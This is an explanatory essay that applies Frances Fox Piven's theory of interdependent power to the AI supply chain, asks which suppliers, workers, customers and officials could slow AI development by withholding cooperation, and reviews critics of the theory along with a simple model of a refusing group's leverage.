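# Interdependent power and which actors could withhold cooperation from AI development

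## What AI development needs and who supplies it

Interdependent power is the sociologist Frances Fox Piven's term for the power people have because others depend on their contributions, which they can withhold. A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, needs chips, buildings, electricity, researchers, people to judge its models' answers, computers to run the models on, paying customers and government permits. Most labs produce few of these themselves. Which of the people and organizations that provide them could slow, redirect or stop AI development by declining to take part?

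### One model from chip to customer

Claude, the model family of the frontier lab Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about its suppliers, contracts and costs when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

The chain starts with chip design, done by specialized engineers at a few companies. The research group Epoch AI tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia is the largest, with 80 to 95 percent of the market for top-end AI chips, according to an estimate cited in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025). Anthropic is less dependent on Nvidia than that figure suggests, because it also rents chips designed by Google and Amazon. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*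 (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Anthropic had computing power equal to a million or more of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025.

Chip designers send their plans to a fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of AI chips, according to Muldoon and colleagues, which limits the benefit of having three designers to choose from. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, for AI and everything else, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Taiwanese news report *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) puts the next two firms, Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9 and 5.4 percent, and adds that AI orders are keeping TSMC's advanced production lines full. The smaller firms probably could not absorb TSMC's orders. TSMC in turn buys the machines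 that print the finest circuit patterns from the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that makes them. A step like this, with few suppliers and no quick replacement, is called a chokepoint.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (Jie 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Samsung may already have taken the lead, as the investment bank Bernstein estimates that it passed SK hynix in the third quarter (권 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). So one maker can gain on another within months, but the three have little spare capacity. SK hynix says its business is limited by supply, and it has long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter*).

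The finished chips go into data centers, which account for most of the spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to make more than $720 billion in capital investments in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). The companies' own forecasts are $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

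Electricians, pipefitters, equipment installers and many other tradespeople build data centers, working for contractors who compete for the work. No firm dominates construction the way TSMC dominates chip fabrication. The crews also account for a small share of the cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a study of data center economics, cites research that puts computing equipment at about 80 percent of the capital cost, which leaves 20 percent for engineering, construction, cooling and electrical systems together. But the study, which calls its conclusions tentative, estimates that a year's delay, whoever causes it, costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Most of the loss is revenue that arrives later than planned, so the figure would be smaller if demand for AI fell.

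Waiting for electricity often delays AI development. AI chips worldwide need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Line crews, plant operators and grid engineers supply that power, and a site can usually get a connection from only one local utility. The equipment is scarce too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report average waits of more than two years for large transformers in North America, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site. The Colossus data center in Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built, uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. Most operators plan to use on-site power only until the grid connection arrives, since it costs more and gets harder to manage at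 the largest sites.

Research and engineering is the step that a lab does mostly for itself. Its staff design the model, prepare the data, run the training and keep the finished system working. Few companies compete at this level. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most computing power are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a lower total of $8.9 billion for all computing, but also puts the share spent on serving customers at less than a third.

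Researchers also need human feedback. Data annotators write sample answers, compare the system's outputs, label examples and flag harmful material, and the lab uses their judgments to train and test the model. Labs usually hire annotators through outside contractors, and many of these workers live in poorer countries. It is difficult to establish how many contractors serve a given model because, as Muldoon and colleagues note, companies in the AI supply chain often treat the names of their suppliers as strategic secrets. The link between one contractor, Sama, and its client Meta emerged only through outside investigation.

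Training a model and offering it to the public both require a cloud service, meaning computers that another company owns and rents out. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google and Meta can run their models mostly on their own machines, but Anthropic cannot. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had by then signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Several of the companies it rents from are also its competitors. It rents from Google and has agreed to rent a large part of xAI's Colossus. Anthropic now plans data centers of its own (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic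 plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which would reduce this dependence.

Cloud capacity is tight. Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply and that late deliveries from outside providers had held down the company's spending (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). But a shortage would not necessarily hit the frontier labs first. Epoch AI estimates that the top five labs used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a lab with enough money could outbid other users for some of the rest.

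Customers provide that money. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and Kahn reports that about 80 percent of it came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic, by contrast, is committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of it due however little its customers buy. No customer could exploit this mismatch alone. Sacra, an investment research site, finds that none accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, that the largest five made up about a quarter, and that Anthropic also had some 40 million small customers. Buyers are far more concentrated further up the supply chain, where four or five companies account for about half of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to Epoch AI.

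Governments supply permission. Local boards approve the use of land, regulators approve the terms on which utilities serve new customers, and national governments decide which chips may cross their borders. The number of officials who can refuse varies widely by country. A US project may need agreement from several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators and local governments, while officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

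Most refusals along this chain would affect the next model or data center and leave today's models running. But cloud companies and the utilities that power them could in principle take a model out of service immediately.

| Contribution | Who would have to refuse | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers at about five companies | New generations of chips; fabs can go on making existing designs |
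| Fabrication and memory | Workers at TSMC, ASML or the three memory makers | The supply of new chips; installed chips keep working |
| Construction | Contractors and crews at a site | The opening of that site |
| Electricity | The local utility, its workers or equipment makers | New connections; existing service too, if plant and grid operators stop |
| Research and engineering | Staff of one or more labs | New models, and in time the upkeep of old ones |
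| Human feedback | Annotators and their contractors | Training and testing that rely on human judgment |
| Cloud service | A handful of very large companies | Training and public use, until the lab finds other computers |
| Custom | Many businesses and individuals together | Revenue, and later the means to pay for computing |
| Permission | Local, state or national officials | Building in one place, or sales to one country |

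### What counts as a refusal

Withholding cooperation means declining to supply labor, land, electricity, permission, goods or revenue that a project needs. Examples include a technician who walks out, a county board that denies a permit and a business that cancels its subscription. The term does not cover sabotage, such as an annotator deliberately entering false labels, because sabotage damages other people's work instead of withholding one's own contribution.

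When employees refuse collectively, they usually strike, which means they stop work together to press a demand. A union is an organization through which workers deal with their employer as a group. Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and an employer over a contract that covers the whole group. In mediation, a neutral outsider helps the two sides reach a settlement but cannot impose one. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to call off a strike.

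Labor scholars, following the sociologists Erik Olin Wright and Beverly Silver, distinguish several sources of strength in disputes with employers. Structural power comes from a group's place in the economy and takes two forms. Marketplace bargaining power belongs to people who are scarce and have other jobs to go to, like experienced nurses during a nursing shortage. Workplace bargaining power belongs to people who can halt much other work by stopping their own. A few dozen air traffic controllers, for example, can ground every flight at an airport that employs thousands. Associational power comes from acting together through a union or other organization. Supermarket cashiers are easy to replace one at a time, but a union that calls them all out on strike can close the store. Leverage also depends on how quickly the other side can replace what it has lost.

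Whether a refusal works also depends on what the group is asking for. It may want better pay or terms, a limit on some use of AI, such as a ban on selling a model for surveillance, or a slowdown or halt in development itself. A stoppage that could win better pay could fail badly at halting development, because the concessions cost such different amounts. SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hsiao, and a company that profitable can afford to settle a pay dispute quickly. A lab that accepts a limit on use loses some of its customers. In a halt, Anthropic would lose most of its income but still have to pay its cloud bills, and its rivals could carry on unless their own staff also refused or the refusal came at a supplier they all share.

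The aims can even conflict. Memory chip workers who strike for a bonus and get it go back to making chips, perhaps with less reason to leave. Their strike would show that AI companies depend on them, but not whether they want to slow AI development or could strike long enough to do so.

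## Piven's theory of interdependent power and its critics

Frances Fox Piven has studied protest by poor people since the early 1960s, and has often taken part in it. She was a founding member of the National Welfare Rights Organization, which had more than 20,000 dues-paying members by the end of that decade, according to *The Weight of Movements* (Gross, 2020). She set out her theory of power in her 2007 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, *Can Power from Below Change the World?* (American Sociological Review, 2008). In it she tries to explain why people who lack money, office and weapons sometimes win concessions from people who have them.

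### Power from cooperation

Piven defines power as the ability to sway what other people do even when they resist, a definition that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Scholars who accept this definition usually explain power by resources, the things or traits that one person can use to reward or coerce another, such as money, weapons, expertise and prestige. People at the top of society hold most of the resources that work best and can use one kind to get another, so on this view they should nearly always win.

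Piven agrees that people with more resources usually prevail, but she points to exceptions. Rioting crowds in late medieval cities forced the authorities to create early forms of poor relief. Strikers won labor protections as Europe and the United States industrialized. In Argentina, unemployed workers, who had no employer to strike against, blocked roads until the government began paying unemployment subsidies. A defender of the resource view could reply that these groups were large, and that some lists of power resources include numbers. But numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because air traffic controllers are few and have a great deal of leverage.

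Piven looks at how people cooperate to produce goods, raise children and govern. Anyone whose contribution others rely on has potential power over them, because that person can stop contributing or threaten to stop. Owners control investment and jobs, which gives them power over workers, but workers also have power over owners because they staff the assembly lines. Similarly, a landlord's fields lie idle if the tenants will not farm them. Piven sees democracy and organized labor as familiar examples of this power, since politicians depend on voters to stay in office and manufacturers depend on workers who can shut down production.

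The contribution does not have to be prestigious or well paid. In an interview with the political scientist Lorraine Minnite in *The Power of Disruption* (2015), Piven gave the example of nannies and maids in cities such as New York and London. If they stay home, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may have to stay home too, which disrupts work at their firms.

Piven's most disputed claim is that globalization leaves companies dependent on workers, even though those that can move production to cheaper countries seem to have less to fear from them. As work becomes more specialized, each product depends on more people in more places. A company that outsources replaces its dependence on workers at home with dependence on workers abroad and on the transport and communications that connect them. Just-in-time production adds to this dependence because firms hold little stock to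 use if supplies are interrupted. When copper miners in Peru struck in May 2007, the price of copper in New York rose to an 11-month high. Piven's 2006 book *Challenging Authority* makes a similar point about Walmart. According to *Frances Fox Piven, Challenging Authority*, the sociologist Fred Block's review for Logos, a fairly small number of dockworkers, truck drivers and warehouse staff could interrupt the company's supply lines.

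If Piven is right, many people should have leverage over the supply of AI chips, which pass through a handful of specialized firms in several countries. But she presents this part of the theory as true "in principle" and supports it with illustrations rather than measurements. A longer supply chain can be stopped at more steps, but stopping one does little if the buyer can switch suppliers. The Peruvian case shows that miners could move a world price, but that is not the same as winning their demands. Workers also find it harder to act together when production spreads across countries.

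### Why people seldom use this power

Nannies and miners do not usually get their way, even though others depend on them. Piven argues that interdependent power normally stays latent, meaning that people have it but do not use it. She describes five obstacles to using it.

One obstacle to withdrawing cooperation is that people often have to break rules to do it. Dominant groups write many of the rules, and Piven thinks they do so partly to keep others from withdrawing their cooperation. Her examples run from a 1349 English statute that tied laborers to their employers to modern bans on strikes by public employees. Some rules are compromises. For example, a law that sets conditions for a legal strike restricts strikes but also makes them legitimate. This obstacle is much greater for some groups than for others. A public employee who strikes may be breaking the law, while a researcher who resigns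 or a farmer who refuses to sell a field usually is not.

People must also recognize that others depend on them. Families have tended to value a husband's wages over a wife's housework, and Piven thinks societies similarly give investors more credit than workers for what the two produce together. The labor movements of Europe and North America grew out of a workers' culture that insisted workers deserved more of the credit, with songs about how they had plowed the prairies and laid the railroads.

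Workers also have to coordinate to use their power. A nanny who stays home disrupts one family, but many nannies would have to stay home to affect a city's economy. Owners have an advantage because a company can close a plant without organizing anybody. Mines and factories once helped workers coordinate by bringing together many people with the same grievances, but those workforces have shrunk in rich countries. In 2007 unions were still experimenting with cross-border alliances, such as one for Boeing workers in seven countries, and Piven thought much of the effort was wishful.

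A group that does act together must then endure the consequences. Strikers still have rent to pay, and boycotters have to do without the product. The other side may retaliate or leave. Employers can replace strikers or move away, and small businesses fled poor American neighborhoods after the riots of the 1960s. Retaliation can also be deadly. Farmers south of Calcutta who refused to sell their land for a petrochemical plant got the authorities to shelve the plan, at least for a time, but 14 of them died in the conflict. Piven suggests that people can hold out most easily when they gain little from the relationship. Villagers near an oil field, for instance, may see so little of the revenue that they hardly miss it.

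Finally, people have ties to family, church or party that may pull them away from a protest. Methodist preachers in early nineteenth-century England threatened parishioners with hellfire if they joined the Luddites, textile workers who rebelled against new machinery. Such ties can also help a protest, as when churches supported the Solidarity movement in Poland and the civil rights movement in the United States.

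A group that has overcome these obstacles once may not manage it again. People remember the tactics that won, and their organizations keep repeating them after the conditions that made them work have gone.

### From disruption to interdependent power

Piven developed the theory from an earlier argument about protest that she made with her husband, the sociologist Richard Cloward. In 1963 they wrote that poor people have few ordinary means of political influence and so depend on tactics such as rent strikes, boycotts and sit-ins, according to Democracy Uprising's *Can Frances Fox Piven's Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?* Their book *Poor People's Movements* (1977) applied the idea to the American movements of unemployed workers and industrial workers in the 1930s, and to the later civil rights and welfare rights movements. They concluded that poor people win concessions through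 mass defiance, mostly at moments of political instability. They argued that organizers wasted these moments when they responded by building formal membership organizations.

The book already explained disruption as people withholding their usual cooperation, which gave them more leverage the more others depended on their contribution. *Challenging Authority* and the 2007 address turned this into a general theory of what Piven now called interdependent power, and the address applies it to families and churches as well as politics. Many scholars used "disruptive" for protest that was noisy, disorderly or violent, but Piven thought noise and disorder could not explain the victories. She told Minnite that withdrawing cooperation "is in effect a strike", and she applies the idea to people without jobs too. Readers disagree about how much the theory added to the earlier work. Block thinks the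 2006 book gave that work a theoretical foundation, while Swarts (2007), in *Social Movements and Organization Theory and Challenging Authority*, describes the book as an updated restatement of the old thesis that fleeting mass disruption brings reform and lasting organization does not.

Some of Piven's evidence fits poorly with her definition of disruption as withheld cooperation. The Peruvian miners and the Indian farmers did withhold something. But the Argentine protesters blocked other people's traffic, and the militants in the Niger Delta, whom Piven also cites in the address, took oil workers hostage and blew up oil and gas facilities. Block's summary of *Challenging Authority* includes the abolitionist raid on Harpers Ferry and the urban riots of the 1960s. Piven and Cloward's best-known plan, a 1966 proposal to enroll so many eligible people that the welfare system would buckle, relied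 on adding claims rather than withdrawing anything. These cases may show that poor people can force concessions, but they are weak evidence about what people can achieve by peacefully declining to work, sell or grant permission.

Piven acknowledges that interdependent power has a "dark side". She mentions the mobs that terrified townspeople in late medieval Europe, suicide bombers, and the Western Federation of Miners, an American union that met company and state violence with violence. Even people who refuse peacefully may want something harmful. A group able to delay an AI project could use that power to demand safety testing or to prevent it.

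### Did disruption win the reforms of the 1930s?

Timothy Massad's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* (1980) is the most detailed attack on Piven and Cloward's history. He used the order of events to test their claims that protests by the unemployed forced cities to pay more relief and that strikes forced the federal government to protect unions.

Relief spending did rise steeply, by an average of about 250 percent per city between 1929 and 1931, according to a census study. But protest was much less widespread than the increases. Almost all the large demonstrations took place on a single day, March 6, 1930, and most later protests were in New York, Chicago and Detroit. Relief spending fell in the four months after the March demonstrations, as it did every spring and summer. In "Middletown", the small city that the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd studied, relief costs rose by 600 percent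 between 1929 and 1933 without any protest. Massad thinks cities paid more because the need was enormous and obvious.

His case on labor law also rests on timing. Section 7a of the National Industrial Recovery Act, which recognized workers' right to organize, passed in June 1933 after several years with few strikes. The strikes came afterwards, as workers and employers fought over what the section meant. The Wagner Act, which settled many of those questions in labor's favor, failed in June 1934, when three of the year's four most famous strikes had just taken place or were under way. It passed in 1935, although strikes had not increased. Massad attributes the change to the 1934 elections, which gave the Democrats very large majorities, and to President Roosevelt's break with business. The Supreme Court also helped by striking down the 1933 act, because some opponents then felt free to please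 labor by voting for the new bill, expecting the court to strike it down too.

The years after the Second World War are even harder to reconcile with Piven and Cloward's argument. Strikes caused the loss of more than five times as many working days in 1946 as in 1937, the peak year for strikes during the Depression. Congress responded in 1947 with the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions.

In 2007 Piven still credited the mass strikes of the 1930s with winning the Wagner Act. Massad's chronology does not rule that out, because legislators in 1935 could have been reacting to the previous year's strikes, and he grants that strikes may have kept labor law on the agenda. But if the theory allows a delay of any length, it can fit almost any sequence of events. On relief, Massad's argument is stronger, since spending rose in so many places where nobody protested.

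### Statistical tests

Comparing many cities gives better support for the argument that disruption works. In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, the sociologists Biggs and Andrews (2015) studied the sit-ins of 1960, in which black college students took seats at lunch counters that refused to serve them. They collected data on 334 cities in the American South. Students held sit-ins in 66 of them that spring, according to Biggs's project page, *The Wave of Sit-In Protests in the American South, 1960*. Biggs and Andrews examined which cities desegregated their lunch counters over the following two years.

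Students may have protested mainly where they were likely to win, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Biggs and Andrews therefore accounted for conditions that could have produced both the protest and the victory, such as strong local civil rights groups, sympathetic politics and a favorable economy. They still found that sit-ins greatly increased a city's chance of desegregating. The result is especially important because several other recent studies had not found any benefit from protest. Because the study was not an experiment, some unmeasured difference between the cities could account for part of the effect.

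It is also only a partial test of Piven's theory. The students disrupted the stores' business by occupying seats, but they did not withdraw anything the stores relied on. Biggs and Andrews also argue that protest works partly by winning over bystanders, who do not depend on the protesters.

*The Political Response to Black Insurgency* (Fording 2001) compares black political violence in the American states during the 1960s and 1970s with each state's welfare and imprisonment rates over time. Pluralists hold that officials expand welfare after unrest in response to citizens' demands. According to the rival "social control" account, which Piven and Cloward had helped to develop, officials are mainly trying to restore order. Fording's results largely support the social control account. Unrest can therefore bring benefits from a government that has not accepted the protesters' aims, but such a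 government has less reason to keep paying for them once the unrest ends. Because Fording measured violence, his results are weak evidence about peaceful refusals.

### Disruption and organization

*Poor People's Movements* angered many organizers by arguing that organizers had often done harm. Massad replies that organizations produced the disruptions Piven and Cloward most admired. The Communist Party staged the demonstrations of March 6, 1930. The United Auto Workers carefully planned the sit-down strikes against General Motors, choosing places where a few men could stop the company. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union that distrusted formal organization, won a textile strike in Lawrence, Massachusetts, in 1912 but then failed to protect the strikers from reprisals.

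The sociologists William Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler made a similar objection in *Organizing the Poor* (1984), arguing that organizations can start and sustain disruption as well as dampen it. Cloward and Piven published a reply the same year. They had already narrowed their claim in a new introduction to their own book in 1979, saying that they objected to mass-membership bureaucracies, not to organization as such. Piven narrowed it further in her later theory by counting coordination among the things people need before they can use their power. But she has kept her original suspicion of organizations, telling Gross in 2020 that movements lose momentum when they build organizations that cooperate with local governments.

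The statistical evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. In an earlier analysis of the 1960 sit-ins, Andrews and Biggs found that organizations made protest only modestly more likely. A similar study by the sociologists Carol Conell and Samuel Cohn found that unionization had no effect on strikes by French coal miners between 1890 and 1935. But both studies are about whether people protest, and an organization might matter more afterwards, when strikers need money to hold out or someone to enforce the agreement.

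### Votes, exit and the problem of testing

Piven has largely come to accept Massad's explanation of the Wagner Act, that labor won because the Democrats needed its votes. She told Minnite that a movement's effect on electoral politics largely determines whether it succeeds. Politicians build majorities by avoiding issues that divide their supporters, and movements force those issues into the open. A party that depends on the protesters' votes will first try to appease them with sympathetic words. This encourages the movement, as Democratic platforms encouraged civil rights activists, and the conflict grows until politicians make real concessions to hold their coalition together. Officials who do not need the protesters or their sympathizers can send in troops, as American officials often did in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

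In Piven's theory, disruption succeeds when the political conditions are right. This makes the theory more plausible but less useful for prediction, because Piven does not say precisely how to recognize those conditions beforehand. Block, who admires *Challenging Authority*, complains that Piven never explains when dockworkers could use their position without provoking severe repression, or how a movement could ensure elites are divided when it acts.

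The theory also has difficulty when the stronger side can leave. Massad wrote in 1980 that local outbursts would do little to corporations with automated technology and capital they could move abroad. Piven replies that a company that leaves one group of workers becomes dependent on another. That is true, but it does not help the workers left behind, and the new ones may be content with the terms. Her own example of Sudan shows the limits of this reply. Western oil companies withdrew in the 1990s under pressure from human rights groups and local rebels, and Chinese, Malaysian and Indian companies replaced them. Piven takes cases like this as reassurance that people who hold a valuable resource will find other bidders. But the new bidders were a problem for anyone who wanted the drilling to stop, as rival labs would be for a group trying to halt AI development.

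The theory is also hard to falsify. If a group refuses to cooperate and wins, the victory shows that it had power, while if it loses or never acts, Piven can say that one of the five obstacles kept its power latent. Massad noticed a similar danger in the debate over relief. He wrote that it would be "difficult to disprove" a claim that protests in a few cities had raised spending everywhere, though he added that Piven and Cloward did not make that claim. Piven told Gross that the question to ask about any group is which institutions it has the capacity to disrupt, but she offers no way to measure that capacity. A fair test would require estimating, before a dispute, how much of the group's contribution the other side could replace, how long that side could manage without the rest, and how long the group could hold out. If groups that looked strong on all three measures still kept losing,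 dependence would matter less than Piven believes.

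## How to estimate the leverage of a group that refuses

Testing Piven's theory on a dispute that hasn't happened yet requires estimating how much the other side would lose from a refusal and how much it would lose by giving in. Sociologists and labor scholars have identified most of the factors behind these estimates, though usually without putting numbers on them.

### Dependence in both directions

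The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power belongs to a relationship rather than a person, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. He treated A's power over B as equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. A home builder who badly wants a loan depends heavily on the only lender in town, but much less on any one of ten lenders.

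A usually depends on B as well, so Emerson measured A's advantage as the difference between the two dependences. He listed four ways the weaker side can narrow this difference. It can want less from the relationship, find other partners, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or combine with others so that the stronger side has no other partners. Emerson's example of combining is organized labor. But companies can use these methods too. A lab that fears losing its researchers can train replacements, or offer pay and prestige that the researchers would not find elsewhere. The group's leverage may therefore shrink between the estimate and the refusal.

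### A simple model

Emerson left open how want and availability combine, because he thought only evidence could settle it. A model has to choose, and a simple choice is:

loss = L × (1 − s) × (T − B), or zero if T is below B

L is the target's daily loss if the contribution stopped completely and nothing replaced it. Substitution, s, is the share of the contribution that the target can replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The buffer, B, is the number of days the target can run on stocks, spare capacity or finished work. Endurance, T, is the number of days the group can hold out. The refusal has leverage when the loss exceeds C, the cost of conceding. For simplicity, this treats L and s as fixed throughout the stoppage, though both usually change.

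Suppose a company would lose $10 million a day if its workers refused to work and nobody replaced them. It can replace 60 percent of the work and run normally for the first 10 days, and the workers can hold out for 30. The company would lose $4 million on each of the last 20 days, or $80 million in total, so it would do better to grant a demand that costs $50 million. The table shows how easily that result changes.

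| Case | L per day | s | B | T | Loss | C | Does the refusal have leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay demand | $10 million | 0.6 | 10 days | 30 days | $80 million | $50 million | Yes |
| More substitution | $10 million | 0.8 | 10 days | 30 days | $40 million | $50 million | No |
| Longer buffer | $10 million | 0.6 | 20 days | 30 days | $40 million | $50 million | No |
| Demand to stop a product line | $10 million | 0.6 | 10 days | 30 days | $80 million | $2 billion | No |

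Raising substitution from 60 to 80 percent halves the loss, because the company goes without 20 percent of the work instead of 40. Substitution may rise like this as AI systems take over more tasks. The workers could make up for it by holding out longer. They need T to exceed B + C / (L × (1 − s)), which is 22.5 days at 60 percent substitution and 35 days at 80 percent.

### Finding the numbers

L is easy to overestimate, because the value of what stops is usually much larger than the resulting loss. In 2004, the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach received about $500 million of containerized imports a day. But the Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Costs of Disruptions in Container Shipments* (2006) estimated that a one-week shutdown would reduce output by only $65–150 million a day, according to the extract in Econbrowser's *The economic impact of a disruption to container trade*.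 The loss was presumably smaller because much of the cargo would still have arrived, but late.

Losses can also grow as a stoppage continues. In 2014, during contract talks covering 13,600 dockworkers, two business associations published a study that put the cost of a prolonged shutdown of the West Coast ports at up to $2.5 billion a day. *West Coast Port Shutdown Could Cost $2.5B Per Day* (2014) reports that the damage would increase with time. The associations represented manufacturers and retailers, who had an interest in keeping the ports open. Both estimates also cover the whole economy, whereas L counts only the target's losses. Port operators may lose far less than the firms waiting for their cargo, so they could be slower to settle.

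In work that includes *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to compare workers' disruptive power by estimating how much a strike in each industry would affect the others. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy*, a review of a book that draws on Perrone, reports that this power had some effect on wages but little on how often workers struck. The reviewer suggests that well-placed workers may have won higher wages just by threatening to strike. Their industries may also have paid more for other reasons.

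Another weakness of Perrone's method is that input-output tables show what an industry buys but not whether it could switch suppliers. The method also treats everyone in an industry alike, although an electrician and an accountant at the same utility have very different leverage. To address the second problem, *Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, combines the tables with data on who works in each industry to measure each occupation's position.

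In a book reviewed in New Politics, the historian John Womack advises organizers to look for the points where one process connects to another, because a stoppage there spreads. He thinks position matters more than skill. His example is the janitors of a high-rise office building, which soon becomes unusable without them. In the model, these janitors have a high L, but they may also have a high s, since the owner can call another cleaning company. Womack's theory is better for finding where a stoppage would do damage than for predicting whether the damage would last.

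Beverly Silver's work on car workers in the 1930s shows how a group can have a high L and still be easy to replace. According to a summary by the socialist site rs21, assembly lines required little skill, which reduced workers' marketplace bargaining power, but a small group could stop the whole line. The General Motors strikers occupied the plants, which made it hard for the company to bring in replacements despite high unemployment. A group that stays home doesn't block replacements in this way, so its s may be much higher.

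The method may work less well for research or data annotation than for factories. A reviewer for PM Press (2024) doubts that Womack's ideas, which come from industry and transport, carry over to work that needs less capital. It is much easier to tell when a port has stopped than when a research project has. Buffers also depend on which contribution stops, since a lab has a long buffer against a strike at a fab but little against a power cut.

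Endurance is probably the hardest number to estimate because it depends on organization as well as money. In *No Magic Bullet*, Fox-Hodess (2023) studied dockworkers, who hold about as strategic a position in world trade as any group. Colombia's powerful national dockworkers' union collapsed when the government privatized the ports in the early 1990s, and three decades later dockworkers there were still struggling for basic recognition. If workers cannot organize a stoppage, T is zero and the size of L makes no difference.

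### Why a limit costs more than a raise

In *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes* (2010), the political scientist Joseph Luders argues that targets of protest decide whether to give in by comparing disruption costs, which the movement imposes on them, with concession costs, which they expect to bear if they agree. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses he predicts. A target gives in when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and resists when the reverse is true. If both are high, it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both are low, it follows local custom.

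The 1960 sit-ins raised a city's odds of desegregating about fivefold, which is good evidence that disruption costs matter. Biggs and Andrews also found that cities were more likely to desegregate where black residents had economic leverage. Concession costs mattered too, because white customers might boycott a store that desegregated. In Austin, the managers of two national chains refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores did too. AI companies might behave similarly, because a lab would lose fewer customers by accepting a limit on its models if its competitors accepted the same limit.

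A demand to stop a product line usually has a much larger C than a pay demand. Suppose the invented company expects a product to earn $2 billion over its remaining life, beyond what the same staff and computers could earn elsewhere in the business. The workers who could win a $50 million raise after 22.5 days would need to hold out for 510 days to make stopping the product the cheaper option, or 210 days if the company could replace none of their work. A 30-day stoppage would be enough if it cost the company $250 million a day before substitution instead of $10 million. A union that can win a pay dispute, such as the one at Samsung, may therefore have far too little leverage to stop its employer from selling chips to AI companies.

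A demand with high concession costs can also provoke a harsher response. *Dynamics of political protests*, a study of many countries from 1990 to 2014, found that governments tended to use coercion when concession costs were high and to accommodate protesters when disruption costs were high. Coercion can shorten T, so a group that raises its demands may be less able to hold out long enough to win them.

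### What the model leaves out

In the model, the target knows how long the group will last. A company that is certain the workers will hold out for 30 days should settle at once, since settling costs $50 million and the stoppage would cost $80 million. But suppose it thinks they are as likely to give up on day 12 as to last all 30 days. It can wait until day 12, lose $8 million, and pay the $50 million only if they are still out. Waiting costs $33 million on average, so the company will let the stoppage begin.

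Workers who show in advance that they can sustain a strike may not need a long one, or any at all. During contract talks at the Romanian carmaker Dacia, the union escalated from protests to slowdowns to short stoppages. Researchers cited in Roar attribute the workers' relatively fast wage growth to these threats, which management believed because the union had struck before. Counting days lost to strikes would understate this union's power. It can also overstate the power of other groups. Rosenfeld found in *Desperate measures* that strikes in the United States between 1984 and 2002 no longer raised workers' pay overall.

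Repression is a more serious omission, because it is most likely where the model predicts the most leverage. Fox-Hodess argues that governments intervene more often in strategic industries because stoppages in them hurt many other businesses and workers and can turn the public against the strikers. Portuguese dockworkers reduced this risk by building a coalition that included unemployed people. They combined targeted strikes with a public campaign and won a major victory over plans to bring in non-union labor.

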